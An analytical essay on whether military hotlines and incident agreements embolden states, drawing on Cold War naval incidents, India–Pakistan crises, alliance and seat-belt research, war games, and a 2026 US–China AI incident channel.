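On 12 February 1988 two American warships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed. They were asserting the right of innocent passage, which lets a ship cross another country's territorial waters if it does nothing threatening. Soviet regulations did not allow foreign warships this right in the Black Sea. Aceves (1993), in *Diplomacy at Sea*, quotes the messages the two ships sent afterwards. A Soviet frigate warned the *Caron* by radio that it had orders to prevent violations and that the "extreme measure is to strike your ship with one of ours". Minutes later, Soviet frigates scraped along the sides of both ships, damaging the *Yorktown*'s hull and two of its missile canisters. Nobody was hurt, and both American ships held their course and left within two hours.

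Soviet responses to these visits had become more dangerous since the 1972 agreement. In 1968 Soviet ships had followed two American destroyers around the Black Sea. In August 1979 Soviet warplanes staged more than thirty mock missile attacks on another pair, and in 1984 Soviet aircraft fired cannon rounds into the wake of the *David R. Ray*. When the *Yorktown* and the *Caron* made a similar passage in 1986, the Soviets protested but did not physically block them, as the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported.

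The agreement may have helped embolden the Soviets. The CIA thought that the Soviet leadership had almost certainly approved the ramming, and may have expected minor collisions to look like "a firm but measured response". Leaders are more likely to approve a minor collision if they are confident that it won't escalate. The Soviet officers later said that no one on the bridge had put on a life jacket, and that American sailors had waved and taken pictures. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, regards the affair as a success for the agreement for much the same reason, since both governments wanted a confrontation and their crews could carry it out without misunderstanding each other.

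However, nobody has produced a Soviet document that mentions the agreement as a reason for the ramming. The agreement also covered only the high seas, so it was unclear whether it applied to this encounter. The *Caron*'s crew reported the collision as a violation, while Moscow maintained that the ships were inside its territory. The CIA suggested that Soviet leaders wanted to look firm after a young West German landed a small plane in Red Square.

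The American visits began in 1960, 12 years before the 1972 agreement, and by the 1980s the Navy was making two or three a year. The Carter administration set up the formal freedom of navigation programme in 1979 because it believed that a country that doesn't contest an excessive claim may lose its rights. Aceves quotes officials at length on this legal reasoning, and none of them mentions feeling safer because of the agreement's rules.

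The agreement's yearly meeting may even have led the Americans to hold back. At the summer 1988 meeting, a Soviet admiral called the American passages "unnecessarily provocative". Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who led the American delegation, agreed and recommended to Washington that "we back off", according to McKinney. Griffiths also credits the frank discussion at that meeting with helping the two governments settle the dispute.

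The State Department drew a different lesson, saying that the Soviets began to negotiate seriously only after the collisions. If that's right, danger helped to produce a settlement, as Schelling's theory would predict, though both sides had to give something up. In September 1989 the Soviets accepted that warships have a right of innocent passage and changed their regulations. The Americans replied that the United States no longer had any reason to demonstrate the right in Soviet waters, and Aceves records no further American incursions there.

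Another agreement, signed that June, shows why the scope of such a deal matters. It set out how the two militaries should avoid dangerous activities near each other, but did not change navigation rights. The passages ended because of the agreement about the law. McKinney thinks that Washington and Beijing could make a similar bargain over the South China Sea. It would be harder to reach than the Soviet one, because the Soviet Union had a global navy and shared the American interest in sailing freely. Pedrozo considers the Chinese and American views of the law of the sea impossible to reconcile.

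There are other reasons not to expect the Soviet experience to repeat itself with China. Susan Thornton, a retired American diplomat writing for the Stimson Center, points out that Washington and Moscow reached their agreements while relations were improving and had roughly equal arsenals. American and Soviet ships and planes also met all over the world, whereas most worrying US–China encounters happen close to China. Soviet spy ships could sit just outside American territorial waters, so each side could respond to the other roughly in kind.

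The agreement also brought the Soviet Navy prestige by making the Americans treat it as an equal. Pedrozo opposed a similar agreement with China in 2012 partly because he didn't want to raise the standing of the Chinese navy, which had no aircraft carrier in service at the time. His objection reverses the legitimation claim, since here an American was worried about what an agreement would concede to China. His comparison of the two fleets is now badly out of date.

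### Lebow's warning about overconfidence

Even if a safety agreement doesn't lead to more patrols, it could make leaders overconfident about surviving a crisis. The American political scientist Richard Ned Lebow made this argument about crisis management in general in *Nuclear Crisis Management: A Dangerous Illusion* (1987). Many officials had concluded from the Cuban Missile Crisis that calm leaders with good information could end a nuclear crisis safely. Lebow thought this was mostly an illusion. He wrote that a crisis could lead to nuclear war if a government struck first because it expected to be attacked, if leaders lost control of their own forces, or if they misjudged how far they could push a rival.

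Precautions against one of these dangers can make another worse. For example, a government that fears a surprise attack may put its missiles on alert and let more officers fire them, which makes an unauthorised launch more likely. Better communication doesn't change the war plans behind such decisions. Lebow therefore wanted governments to concentrate on avoiding crises and changing their forces and plans in peacetime. His worry matches the case in the worked example where a state trusts a channel that doesn't work.

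The events of 1983 support part of his argument. Soviet intelligence had been on alert since 1981 for signs of an American nuclear attack, and Fischer thinks the fear was mostly genuine and that American naval exercises may have contributed to it. In May 1984 an American intelligence estimate played down the scare and treated Soviet statements about it largely as propaganda. The Americans were indeed too sure that they understood the situation, but their mistake was about what Soviet leaders believed, and there is no sign that the hotline or the naval agreement caused it. American commanders had also been trying to keep the Soviets uncertain, whereas crisis-management mechanisms are meant to reduce uncertainty.

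One reply to Lebow is that mechanisms address some of the things that make crises dangerous. Witherspoon and colleagues cite the negotiation expert William Ury, who listed four: too little time, high stakes, missing information and too few usable options. A hotline can supply information and sometimes give leaders more time. It can't lower the stakes, and Lebow is right that it is dangerous for a leader to believe it can.

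Griffiths also replies that even a government that provokes an incident on purpose needs its rival to understand the message, so giving up on communication would make deliberate confrontations more dangerous too. The Incidents at Sea Agreement fits Lebow's own advice rather well, because officers used it to deal with bad habits in peacetime, before those habits caused a crisis. Lebow's criticism applies better to the idea that a phone call can rescue leaders who have already put their nuclear forces on alert.

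### Yusuf's theory of brokered bargaining

When the United States helps to end a crisis between India and Pakistan, it may offer aid, promise to pressure the other side, or give a leader political cover for backing down. This makes getting out of the crisis less damaging for the two rivals, so it could create moral hazard in the strict sense.

In *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments* (2018), Moeed Yusuf, a scholar who later became Pakistan's national security adviser, developed a theory of crises between regional nuclear powers that he calls brokered bargaining. In such a crisis, a stronger outsider wants above all to prevent a nuclear war, and both rivals know this. Each tries to look willing to fight, to frighten its rival and to frighten the outsider into pressing that rival for concessions. But each also wants the outsider's support, so neither can ignore its demands for too long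 without risking that support.

The theory therefore predicts both risk-taking and restraint. A country may mobilise its army to get Washington's attention, then hold back from attacking to avoid losing Washington's sympathy. Whether the prospect of mediation makes war more likely depends on which effect is stronger. Evidence that this prospect emboldened a state should show that its leaders expected outside help before they acted, because almost any government will ask for help once a crisis has begun.

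### Four crises between India and Pakistan

In the spring of 1999, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. India fought to retake them but kept its forces on its own side of the line. On 4 July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington to ask President Clinton for help. Bruce Riedel, the White House official who took notes, described the meeting in *American Diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House* (2002). Sharif wanted American involvement in the Kashmir dispute as part of any withdrawal. Clinton refused to reward Pakistan and insisted that its troops go back across the line, and Sharif agreed.

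The best contemporary evidence of what the Pakistani army expected comes from phone calls in late May between its chief, General Pervez Musharraf, and a senior colleague, which India intercepted and published. Both men were pleased at how quickly the fighting had become an international issue. This fits a common view among scholars of the conflict that the planners hoped foreign pressure for a ceasefire would leave Pakistan holding the peaks. But the calls took place after the operation had begun, so they don't show that the generals would have called it off if they had expected no outside help. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before, and the planners may instead have thought that India wouldn't dare to widen the war, as the stability–instability paradox would suggest.

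If Pakistan did expect the United States to protect it from the consequences of starting the fighting, Clinton refused to do so. A mediator can refuse such protection more safely than a government can refuse to answer its own hotline, because the mediator can end the fighting and still make the side that started it withdraw without gaining anything.

In the next crisis, it was India that tried to use American fear of war. After gunmen attacked its parliament in December 2001, India mobilised about half a million troops and demanded that Pakistan act against militant groups. Pakistan mobilised in response. In May 2002 militants killed more than thirty people at an Indian army camp, many of them soldiers' relatives, and war looked likely. The American diplomat Richard Armitage then got Musharraf to promise to permanently stop militants from crossing into Indian Kashmir, and passed the promise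 on to India. India withdrew its troops from the border that autumn.

*US Crisis Management in South Asia's Twin Peaks Crisis* (2006), by Polly Nayak and Michael Krepon, examines the American role using interviews with officials. The Indian mobilisation was aimed at Washington as well as Islamabad, since the Americans needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and had influence in Islamabad. This is good evidence that India took a risk partly to bring the Americans in. But India lost hundreds of soldiers in ten months without a war, many of them to accidents and its own landmines, and it alone bore these losses.

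In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Kashmir. John Bolton, the American national security adviser, told his Indian counterpart that the United States supported India's right to defend itself. Less than two weeks later, Indian aircraft bombed a target near Balakot, the first Indian air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory since 1971. Pakistan sent its own aircraft the next day, shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot, whom it released on 1 March.

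Bolton's statement probably mattered more to India's decision than any hope of mediation. It suggested that Washington would not punish India for a strike, which lowered the diplomatic risk whether or not anyone later stepped in to stop the fighting. Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, wrote in his memoir *Never Give an Inch* (2023) that he spent a night on the phone persuading each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. His account is evidence of what the Americans did after the strikes, but not of what Indian leaders had expected beforehand, and he has an obvious interest in making his own role look large.

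The crisis of May 2025 is the best test, because an American leader said publicly that Washington would stay out. Gunmen had killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Kashmir on 22 April. India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir on 7 May. The next day Vice President JD Vance said that the conflict was "fundamentally none of our business". If the two governments had been relying on American help, his statement should have made them more careful. But the fighting grew over the next two days, and on 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one close to the army's headquarters. The two governments may have doubted Vance, and rightly, because he and Secretary of State Marco Rubio were soon calling both capitals.

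President Trump announced the ceasefire that day and took credit for it. Pakistan thanked him and later nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize. India insisted that the two militaries had arranged the ceasefire directly and that it had accepted no mediation. Each account suits the government giving it, because Pakistan has long wanted outsiders involved in Kashmir and India has long wanted to keep them out. The American calls may have persuaded one or both sides to stop, but neither government has released documents showing that it started fighting because it expected those calls.

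### The armies' own hotline

India and Pakistan also have a hotline between their directors of military operations, which they set up after their 1971 war and normally use every week. After India's strikes on 7 May 2025, the Indian director tried to explain to his Pakistani counterpart that India had aimed only at militants. By his account, the Pakistani side brusquely turned him down and said that a severe response was coming. On the afternoon of 10 May, the Pakistani director called him, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Indian time.

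The line was the same on both days, but now both governments wanted to stop fighting, and the hotline let them agree on a time without anyone else carrying messages. Unlike the American calls, the hotline shifted none of the burden of the fighting onto another country, so it could not have created moral hazard.

The hotline's record in quieter times is also some evidence that it doesn't encourage risk-taking. In 2020 India counted more than 5,000 violations of the ceasefire along the Line of Control. In February 2021 the two officers used the hotline to agree to observe the ceasefire strictly, and the firing almost stopped for several years. The line was open throughout, so it can't explain both the heavy firing and the calm. Again, a change in what the two governments wanted seems to have been decisive.

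South Asia is a poor guide to how the United States and China would behave in a crisis with each other. India and Pakistan share a long land border, and their soldiers face each other every day. India has much stronger conventional forces, but both countries are weak enough for Washington to offer them serious rewards and threaten them with serious punishments. No government has such influence over both Washington and Beijing, so neither can count on an outsider to end a crisis between them.

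China's pressure on its neighbours is a closer parallel. The Philippines, an American treaty ally, might take more risks because it expects American protection, and China might push harder because it expects the United States to restrain the Philippines. Both would be relying on the United States, as India and Pakistan have done. The important difference is that the United States could end up fighting in the war it was trying to prevent.

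## Statistical studies and experiments

In most of the historical cases, a new president took office, a fleet grew or relations improved at about the same time as the mechanism was introduced. Researchers could separate the mechanism's effect from the effects of these changes by comparing many pairs of rivals, some with hotlines and some without, or by running war games in which only some teams have a hotline. Nobody seems to have published either kind of study. The available evidence comes from studies of related forms of protection, such as ceasefire agreements, alliances, drones and car seat belts.

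### The missing study of hotlines

*Call Me Maybe*, a review of hotlines by Founders Pledge, a group that advises charitable donors, found little evidence on whether they work. Washington and Moscow have never released a full list of the occasions when they used theirs. The main exception is the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, for which all the messages are public. Founders Pledge classed about 86 per cent of these messages as attempts to manage the crisis and about 5 per cent as threats. These figures describe how leaders used the line once fighting had started, so they don't measure whether having it had encouraged anyone to take more risks beforehand. Founders Pledge concluded that hotlines might raise or lower the risk of escalation.

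A rough calculation in the same review estimates how many lives a hotline might save, leaving out emboldenment. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year. One such war in five becomes all-out and kills a billion people, and the others kill a million each. A hotline tough enough to survive the early fighting might prevent one in a thousand of the all-out wars, which would save 2,000 lives in an average year. On the same numbers, nuclear war kills about two million people in an average year, so the hotline would do more harm than good if it also raised the yearly chance of war from 1 per cent to just over 1.001 per cent, an increase too small for any study of real crises to detect.

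Researchers have some of the data they would need for a cross-national study. The University of Tübingen's *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures* has yearly entries for 125 pairs of rivals from 1945 to 2006 and lists 303 treaties and organisations meant to reduce mistrust. Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, who compiled it, scored each measure from 1 to 5 by how much effect they expected it to have. A single declaration of peaceful intentions scores 1, the American–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement scores 3, and joint defence planning scores 5. The scores are based on the treaty texts, so a high score means that states made a demanding commitment, whether or not it worked.

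A researcher could match these entries with records of military disputes, but the results would be hard to apply to hotlines. The dataset includes NATO and the East African Community alongside rules for ships. It also generally treats a treaty as in force from the day it is signed, with no end date, so it would not show China's repeated suspensions of military talks.

Counting disputes would also miss some of the risk-taking that the emboldenment claim predicts. A study that counted only escalations would record the determined state in the worked example as a success and overlook its extra operations. To measure both effects, researchers would need yearly counts of patrols and other risky operations, which few rival states publish.

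The other obstacle is that states choose whether to sign. *Confidence-building measures* (Ling 2012), a Stanford dissertation, models agreements to notify a rival of military activities. The rival can exploit advance notice, so in the model these agreements depend on how the gain from exploiting them compares with the harm an accident would do. If that is right, rivals with notification agreements probably worry more about accidents than rivals without them, and might have behaved more carefully anyway. There is also little statistical work. The first quantitative test of whether the Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced dangerous encounters, also in Ling's dissertation, came 40 years after the agreement.

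### Ceasefires and wartime talks

There are better studies of ceasefire agreements. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna asked why peace lasts after some wars and soon collapses after others. She studied international wars that ended between 1946 and 1997 using hazard analysis, which estimates the chance that peace will break down at a given moment if it has lasted until then. Peace lasted longer under stronger agreements, even after Fortna controlled for how decisively one side had won, how costly the war had been and how the two sides compared in strength. The measures that helped included demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, guarantees from outside powers and joint commissions for settling disputes.

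In the later book *Peace Time*, Fortna found that states usually put more effort into agreements where peace was hardest to keep. This counts against the objection that states sign strong agreements when they already intend to keep the peace. If Fortna is right, a simple comparison would understate how useful strong agreements are.

Strong agreements went with longer peace, which counts somewhat against the idea that a safer peace makes former enemies reckless enough to offset the benefit. However, a demilitarised zone keeps armies apart, so it limits risky behaviour directly rather than making that behaviour less dangerous. Of the measures that helped, only the joint commissions closely resemble the yearly US–China maritime talks, and those commissions deal with complaints under a ceasefire that both sides have accepted.

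Talks can also help a state that does not intend to change course. *Words of War*, Eric Min's statistical study of two centuries of wars, finds that enemies negotiate more often when outside pressure for peace is stronger, whether or not they want to stop fighting. A government that only wants relief from the pressure could use a pause for talks to rest and resupply its army, which would be close to the excuse claim. The parallel with hotlines is loose, since an army at war has much more to gain from a pause than a navy on patrol.

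### Alliances

A defence pact is much more like insurance than a hotline is, because an ally promises to bear part of the burden of a war. If protection makes states reckless, the effect should be easier to find among allies than among states with hotlines.

In *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* (2003), Brett Ashley Leeds compared pairs of states year by year to see when one started a militarised dispute, meaning that it threatened, displayed or used force against the other. States were less likely to start a dispute if their target had an ally pledged to defend it. They were more likely to start one if they had an ally pledged to join an attack, or if outside powers had promised to stay out. In *Defense Pacts: A Prescription for Peace?* (2011), Jesse Johnson and Leeds found that states with defence pacts were no more likely than others to start disputes.

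The finding about promises to stay out is the closest these studies come to Stokes and Cooper's worry about emboldening Beijing. But a government that answers a hotline has not promised neutrality, and it can use the call to say that it will defend its ally.

The average also hides differences between allies. Brett Benson argues in *Constructing International Security* (2012) that governments know an ally might exploit their protection and word their promises to prevent it. When the United States signed a defence treaty with Taiwan in 1954, for instance, the two governments exchanged notes requiring joint agreement before force was used from Taiwan's territory, except in emergency self-defence. If most governments take such precautions, the statistics will show little emboldenment, even though unconditional promises might have caused a lot. It is therefore risky to conclude from the alliance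 studies that a mechanism without conditions would be harmless.

In *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts* (2014), Benson, Adam Meirowitz and Kristopher Ramsay model how an ally's support makes the protected state more willing to fight, because it no longer bears the full burden of fighting. That willingness could start a war, but it can also deter a challenger who foresees it. A channel in Schram's model can similarly strengthen a defender's willingness to fight.

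Some studies do find more conflict where states have more protection. Huang, in a University of Chicago thesis, estimated how much military help states could expect from back-up allies, using data on 199 states from 1960 to 2000. A one-standard-deviation increase in this expected help raised the yearly risk of a new militarised dispute by roughly 23 per cent, which would take a pair of states from a 2 per cent risk to about 2.5 per cent. The effect appeared only when at least one of the back-up treaties was deep. A hotline is shallower than even the shallow treaties, because it commits nobody to fight.

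Huang also attributes 88 per cent of the effect to entrenched rivalries. Back-up allies might prolong a rivalry, but states in bad rivalries also have more reason to seek allies. For example, German pressure explains both Britain's guarantee to Poland in March 1939 and the outbreak of war that September, but a simple count would record the case as protection followed by conflict.

Researchers try to correct for this by first estimating which states were likely to get into conflicts anyway. *Deterrence and Restraint*, a study of joint military exercises, does this with a two-stage model. It argues that exercises embolden the participating states by giving them new capabilities and outside support, but that exercises within an alliance reduce escalation because allies can restrain each other. The correction works only for dangers that researchers can measure, so it can't account for a secret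 intelligence report that led leaders to sign an agreement.

### Humanitarian intervention

Alan Kuperman made the best-known case that protection can cause violence in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008). He argued that the hope of rescue by outside powers encourages weak groups to rebel against governments strong enough to massacre them. His evidence came largely from the Balkans. According to Kuperman, Albanian rebels in Kosovo attacked Serbian police in the late 1990s knowing that Serbian forces would retaliate against civilians, and expected the retaliation to bring in NATO, which bombed Yugoslavia in 1999. He gives a similar account of Bosnia's Muslim leaders, who pressed for independence in 1992 despite the threat of a war they could not win alone.

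This is better evidence than anyone has produced for hotlines, because some of the people who took the risk later said they had counted on help. But leaders who got their intervention may exaggerate how well they planned it, and Bosnia's leaders had another strong reason to leave Yugoslavia, since Serbia would have dominated what remained of it. Two cases of rebellion also can't show how many groups hoped for rescue but did not rebel.

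Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams addressed that last problem in *On the Limits of Moral Hazard* (2012). If Kuperman were right, rebellions should have become more common as governments came to accept a responsibility to protect foreign populations from mass killing, but Bellamy and Williams found no such increase. Their test is fairly crude, since many things affect the number of rebellions, and outside powers still intervene so rarely that a group considering rebellion could reasonably have expected no help. Similarly, the US–China hotlines have often failed when someone tried to use them, so leaders could reasonably expect them not to work in a crisis.

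### Communication in the laboratory

*Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, by Meirowitz, Ramsay, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani, presents a mathematical model in which the risk of war discourages states from arming and entering disputes. Anything that makes war less likely may therefore lead them to do more of both. In the version published in 2019, direct talks between two rivals make peace more likely for any given level of arms, but the rivals respond by arming more and end up fighting more often than they would without talks. A mediator who hears from each side privately can avoid this, partly by sometimes keeping an armed state from learning that its opponent is weak.

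This is the strongest mathematical form of the seat-belt objection, because the extra risk-taking more than cancels the benefit. But in the model, the two sides talk in order to bargain over a disputed prize. A call to explain that a collision was an accident doesn't get either side a better settlement, so it gives them less reason to arm.

Psychologists have studied simpler versions of the problem with real people. In an experiment by Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss, pairs of telephone-company employees each ran an imaginary trucking firm and earned more the sooner their truck arrived. The shortest route included a stretch that only one truck could use at a time. In some pairs, one or both players had a gate that could block the other's truck. Pairs without gates made money on average, and pairs with two gates lost the most.

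In an experiment reported in *Studies of Interpersonal Bargaining* (1962), Deutsch and Krauss let the players talk. Most said very little, and the chance to talk made little difference to their earnings. When players were required to talk on every trip, results improved for pairs in which one player had a gate, but not for pairs in which both did. So people who could threaten each other made little use of a channel even when it was free, which is a bit like Beijing not answering its hotline. There was also no sign that talking made players more aggressive, though risking small sums of money is very different from fearing war.

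### War games

Founders Pledge knew of no war game that had tested the effect of having a hotline, and suggested one. Researchers would put teams through the same nuclear crisis, randomly assigning some a working line to the other side and others a line that was down. This would show whether a hotline helps once a crisis has begun. To test whether a hotline encourages risk-taking, the game would have to start earlier, with teams deciding how many patrols to send and how close to send them, knowing whether their line worked. It would also help to tell some teams that their line was unreliable.

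Researchers can't easily use the existing large war games to test whether crisis-management mechanisms encourage states to take more risks. More than 600 people have played the International Crisis Wargame since 2018, according to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Teams of four to six act as a national security cabinet and respond first to a land grab and then to a crisis on the brink of nuclear war. The game has no opposing team, so players have no adversary to contact through a hotline.

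The best experimental evidence on whether protection leads to escalation comes from drones. A state that flies a drone near a rival risks no crew, so it has less to lose from an incident, just as it would if it had a good hotline. *Game of Drones* (2019) describes a war game that Erik Lin-Greenberg ran in 2017 for 28 people with military experience. The players formed seven teams, each acting as planners at an American air operations centre. Every team heard that a hostile country had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Three teams were told that it was a crewed plane and that four Americans had died, and the other four teams were told that it was a drone.

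All three teams that had lost a crew planned air strikes, and most also sent troops across the border to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that had lost a drone planned a strike. They preferred diplomatic protests, armed escorts for later flights and a higher state of alert. Lin-Greenberg considers seven teams too few for statistical analysis, but the split is hard to attribute to chance. If three of the seven teams were going to strike regardless of which aircraft they lost, the chance that all three were assigned the crewed plane is 1 in 35.

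The game began after the aircraft had been lost, so it shows how protection affects retaliation but not whether protection leads states to fly more missions. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Lin-Greenberg argues that states use force more often when they can send drones, but that the resulting crises escalate less. The Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg at Boston University, calls the extra use of force a moral hazard effect. Risk compensation is a better name, since no one else bears the loss.

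Events since then have mostly followed the same pattern. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would have killed about 150 people over an unmanned aircraft. In MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg says that many people expected drones to increase escalation, but that in many cases they haven't. Military action has meanwhile become more widespread. If hotlines work the same way, the Chinese critics could be right that hotlines encourage American patrols but wrong that they make war more likely.

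Evidence from drones may overstate the effect of a hotline, however. Planners know that a drone has no crew, but they can only guess whether someone will answer a hotline, and changes they can't see clearly may not affect them much. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* ran randomised crisis games in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The games varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had built AI into its national security system, which had no observable effect on strategy. This is only one result about a different technology, but it fits the suspicion that small changes in a background risk don't affect planners' decisions.

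Researchers could test hotlines more quickly by having AI models play both sides. League and Dawson (2026) note in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that such games can be run hundreds of times in hours, while running human games dozens of times takes months. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had three models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and the conflict sped up when both sides' statements were highly credible. Taken at face value, these results suggest that being able to send a clear message does not calm a crisis if the message is a threat.

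But League and Dawson got very different behaviour with a different game. Payne's models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulations. In League and Dawson's version, two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute found ways out of the crisis, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. They started using nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave one side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson can't be sure what made the difference, because they ran each version only a few times and their game also let models write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. A hotline experiment with AI players would need to vary the players' goals as well as whether they have a hotline, or it might measure the effect of the instructions instead of the effect of the hotline.

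### What happened with real seat belts

The seat-belt comparison assumes that drivers who wear belts drive more dangerously. The idea owes much to Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist who studied the safety equipment that the US government began to require in new cars in the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without this equipment. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), Peltzman concluded that drivers' behaviour and other offsetting effects had cancelled virtually the whole gain. His figures over time suggested fewer deaths among people in cars, but more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. His comparison between US states did not show this pattern.

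Later research has been much more favorable to seat belts. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) used differences in when American states introduced belt laws. They faced the same selection problem as the alliance studies, because people may buckle up more where the roads are dangerous, which would make belts look ineffective. They therefore looked at the changes in belt use that the laws caused. Laws raised belt use by about 11 percentage points where police could fine only drivers they had stopped for something else, and by about 22 points where police could stop a driver for not wearing a belt.

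Cohen and Einav found that greater seat belt use reduced deaths overall. It did not significantly increase deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, which should have risen if belts had made drivers careless. This suggests that careless driving offset little or none of the safety gain. They estimated that about 500 more lives a year would be saved if every state with the weaker kind of enforcement adopted the stronger kind.

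They also found that belts saved far fewer lives than the government's road-safety agency had expected. This may be because the people whom a law persuades to buckle up are fairly careful drivers who seldom crash, while the most dangerous drivers go on ignoring it. Reckless driving by people wearing belts, as Peltzman proposed, could also explain the shortfall, but it is a less simple explanation.

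Limited evidence suggests that seat belts change how people drive. Wiel Janssen, a Dutch researcher, measured driving in specially equipped cars and reported in 1994 that habitual non-wearers drove somewhat faster and followed other cars more closely once they started wearing belts. Any such effect in the wider population must be small compared with the protection belts give, or Cohen and Einav would probably have found more deaths among people outside the car.

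The evidence on bicycle helmets points the same way. Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies in *Bicycle Helmets and Risky Behaviour* (2019). Eighteen gave no support to the idea that helmets make cyclists take more risks, three had mixed results, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory. When some officials worried in 2020 that face masks would make people careless about Covid-19, Eleni Mantzari and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* that fear of risk compensation was a greater threat to public health than risk compensation itself.

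### When people do compensate

Risk compensation occurs in some settings. In Munich in the 1980s, researchers followed a fleet of taxis, some of which had anti-lock brakes, a new technology that stops the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the others. Observers posing as ordinary passengers found that the drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively.

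In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007), Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit also found that American stock-car racing drivers took more risks as their cars became safer. The extra recklessness offset only part of the safety benefit, even though racing drivers have about as strong a reason to go faster as anyone.

In *Risky Business* (2000), the American road-safety specialist James Hedlund suggested four questions for predicting when people will compensate for a safety measure: whether they notice it, whether it affects them, whether they have a reason to change what they do, and whether they can. A taxi driver feels the brakes working on every trip, earns more by arriving sooner and can easily drive faster. Most people wearing a seat belt soon forget about it and have little to gain from arriving two minutes earlier. Peltzman's findings about pedestrians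 suggest that it also matters who gets hurt. A driver has less reason to be careful if much of the added danger falls on people outside the car.

A military hotline meets some of these conditions better than others. The crew of a reconnaissance plane would hardly notice it because they don't make the calls. Rules about safe distances affect crews more directly, so the Chinese concern that clear rules could make American crews less restrained is more plausible than the same concern about hotlines. Senior officials know about the hotlines, but they also know how often calls have gone unanswered. Serious incidents are years apart, so these officials get little of the feedback that taught the taxi drivers to trust their brakes.

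The motive is stronger because Washington values its patrols for the intelligence they collect and the maritime claims they contest, so it would have a use for extra safety. It is less clear that it could use that safety to run more patrols, since the number of reconnaissance flights seems to depend mostly on other things, such as carrier movements and available bases, but it could still send the same aircraft closer.

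Others would also bear part of the harm from a collision. The Chinese pilot was the only person who died in the 2001 collision near Hainan, and Japan or the Philippines could suffer badly in a war that started with an American patrol. But the United States would suffer badly too, so in that respect an American commander is more like a racing driver than a motorist who might hit a pedestrian. Racing drivers kept most of the caution that their own safety required.

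Chinese pressure on weaker neighbours meets more of the conditions. China wants more control over disputed reefs and has a large coast guard that it can send there at short notice, while Filipino crews bear much of the danger when ships collide or use water cannon. It is doubtful whether Beijing sees a phone line to Washington as protection, given how often it has chosen not to answer.

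## The worry that an AI incident channel excuses faster development

In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed to set up an AI incident channel, a hotline that would let either government warn the other when an AI system causes serious trouble. A government that trusted the channel might worry less about AI accidents and let its companies develop AI faster. It might also cite the channel when critics ask for binding limits on AI, which would be an example of the excuse claim.

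Both worries are inferences from the military debate, because Hu, Stokes and Cooper were writing about ships and aircraft.

### What the two governments agreed

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel on 20 September, at talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Bessent called it a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented it as a way to communicate, not as anything like a treaty. The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing has long wanted to reopen the subject.

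Late on 25 September, after Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its three-sentence passage on the dialogue and the channel, as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), establishes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The passage also provides for another exchange by November and records an agreement on a communication channel for "SI incidents".

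China's account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), came out the next day and lists the channel seventh of eight items. Its wording is almost the same as the American text, but it uses "AI" throughout. The White House had announced that both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

Neither text specifies what counts as an incident, who sends or receives the warning, how soon the other side must reply or what happens next. Even the slow Defense Telephone Link has a procedure with a time limit for replies.

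The two presidents seem to have agreed on a channel and left officials to design it. On 3 October, a week after both announcements, Bessent was still planning to propose a notification process and said he thought Beijing would agree (Brown 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). In a speech in New York on 10 November, he described a direct line for promptly reporting "serious incidents" involving a country's own models. He also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command of them (Lawder and Freifeld 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*).

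Chinese officials have said much less in public. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner about widening cooperation in trade, technology and culture. *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026), a report on the dinner by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网), cites only Bessent for its description of the warning channel. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that neither government had publicly named the channel's staff or set a threshold for using it.

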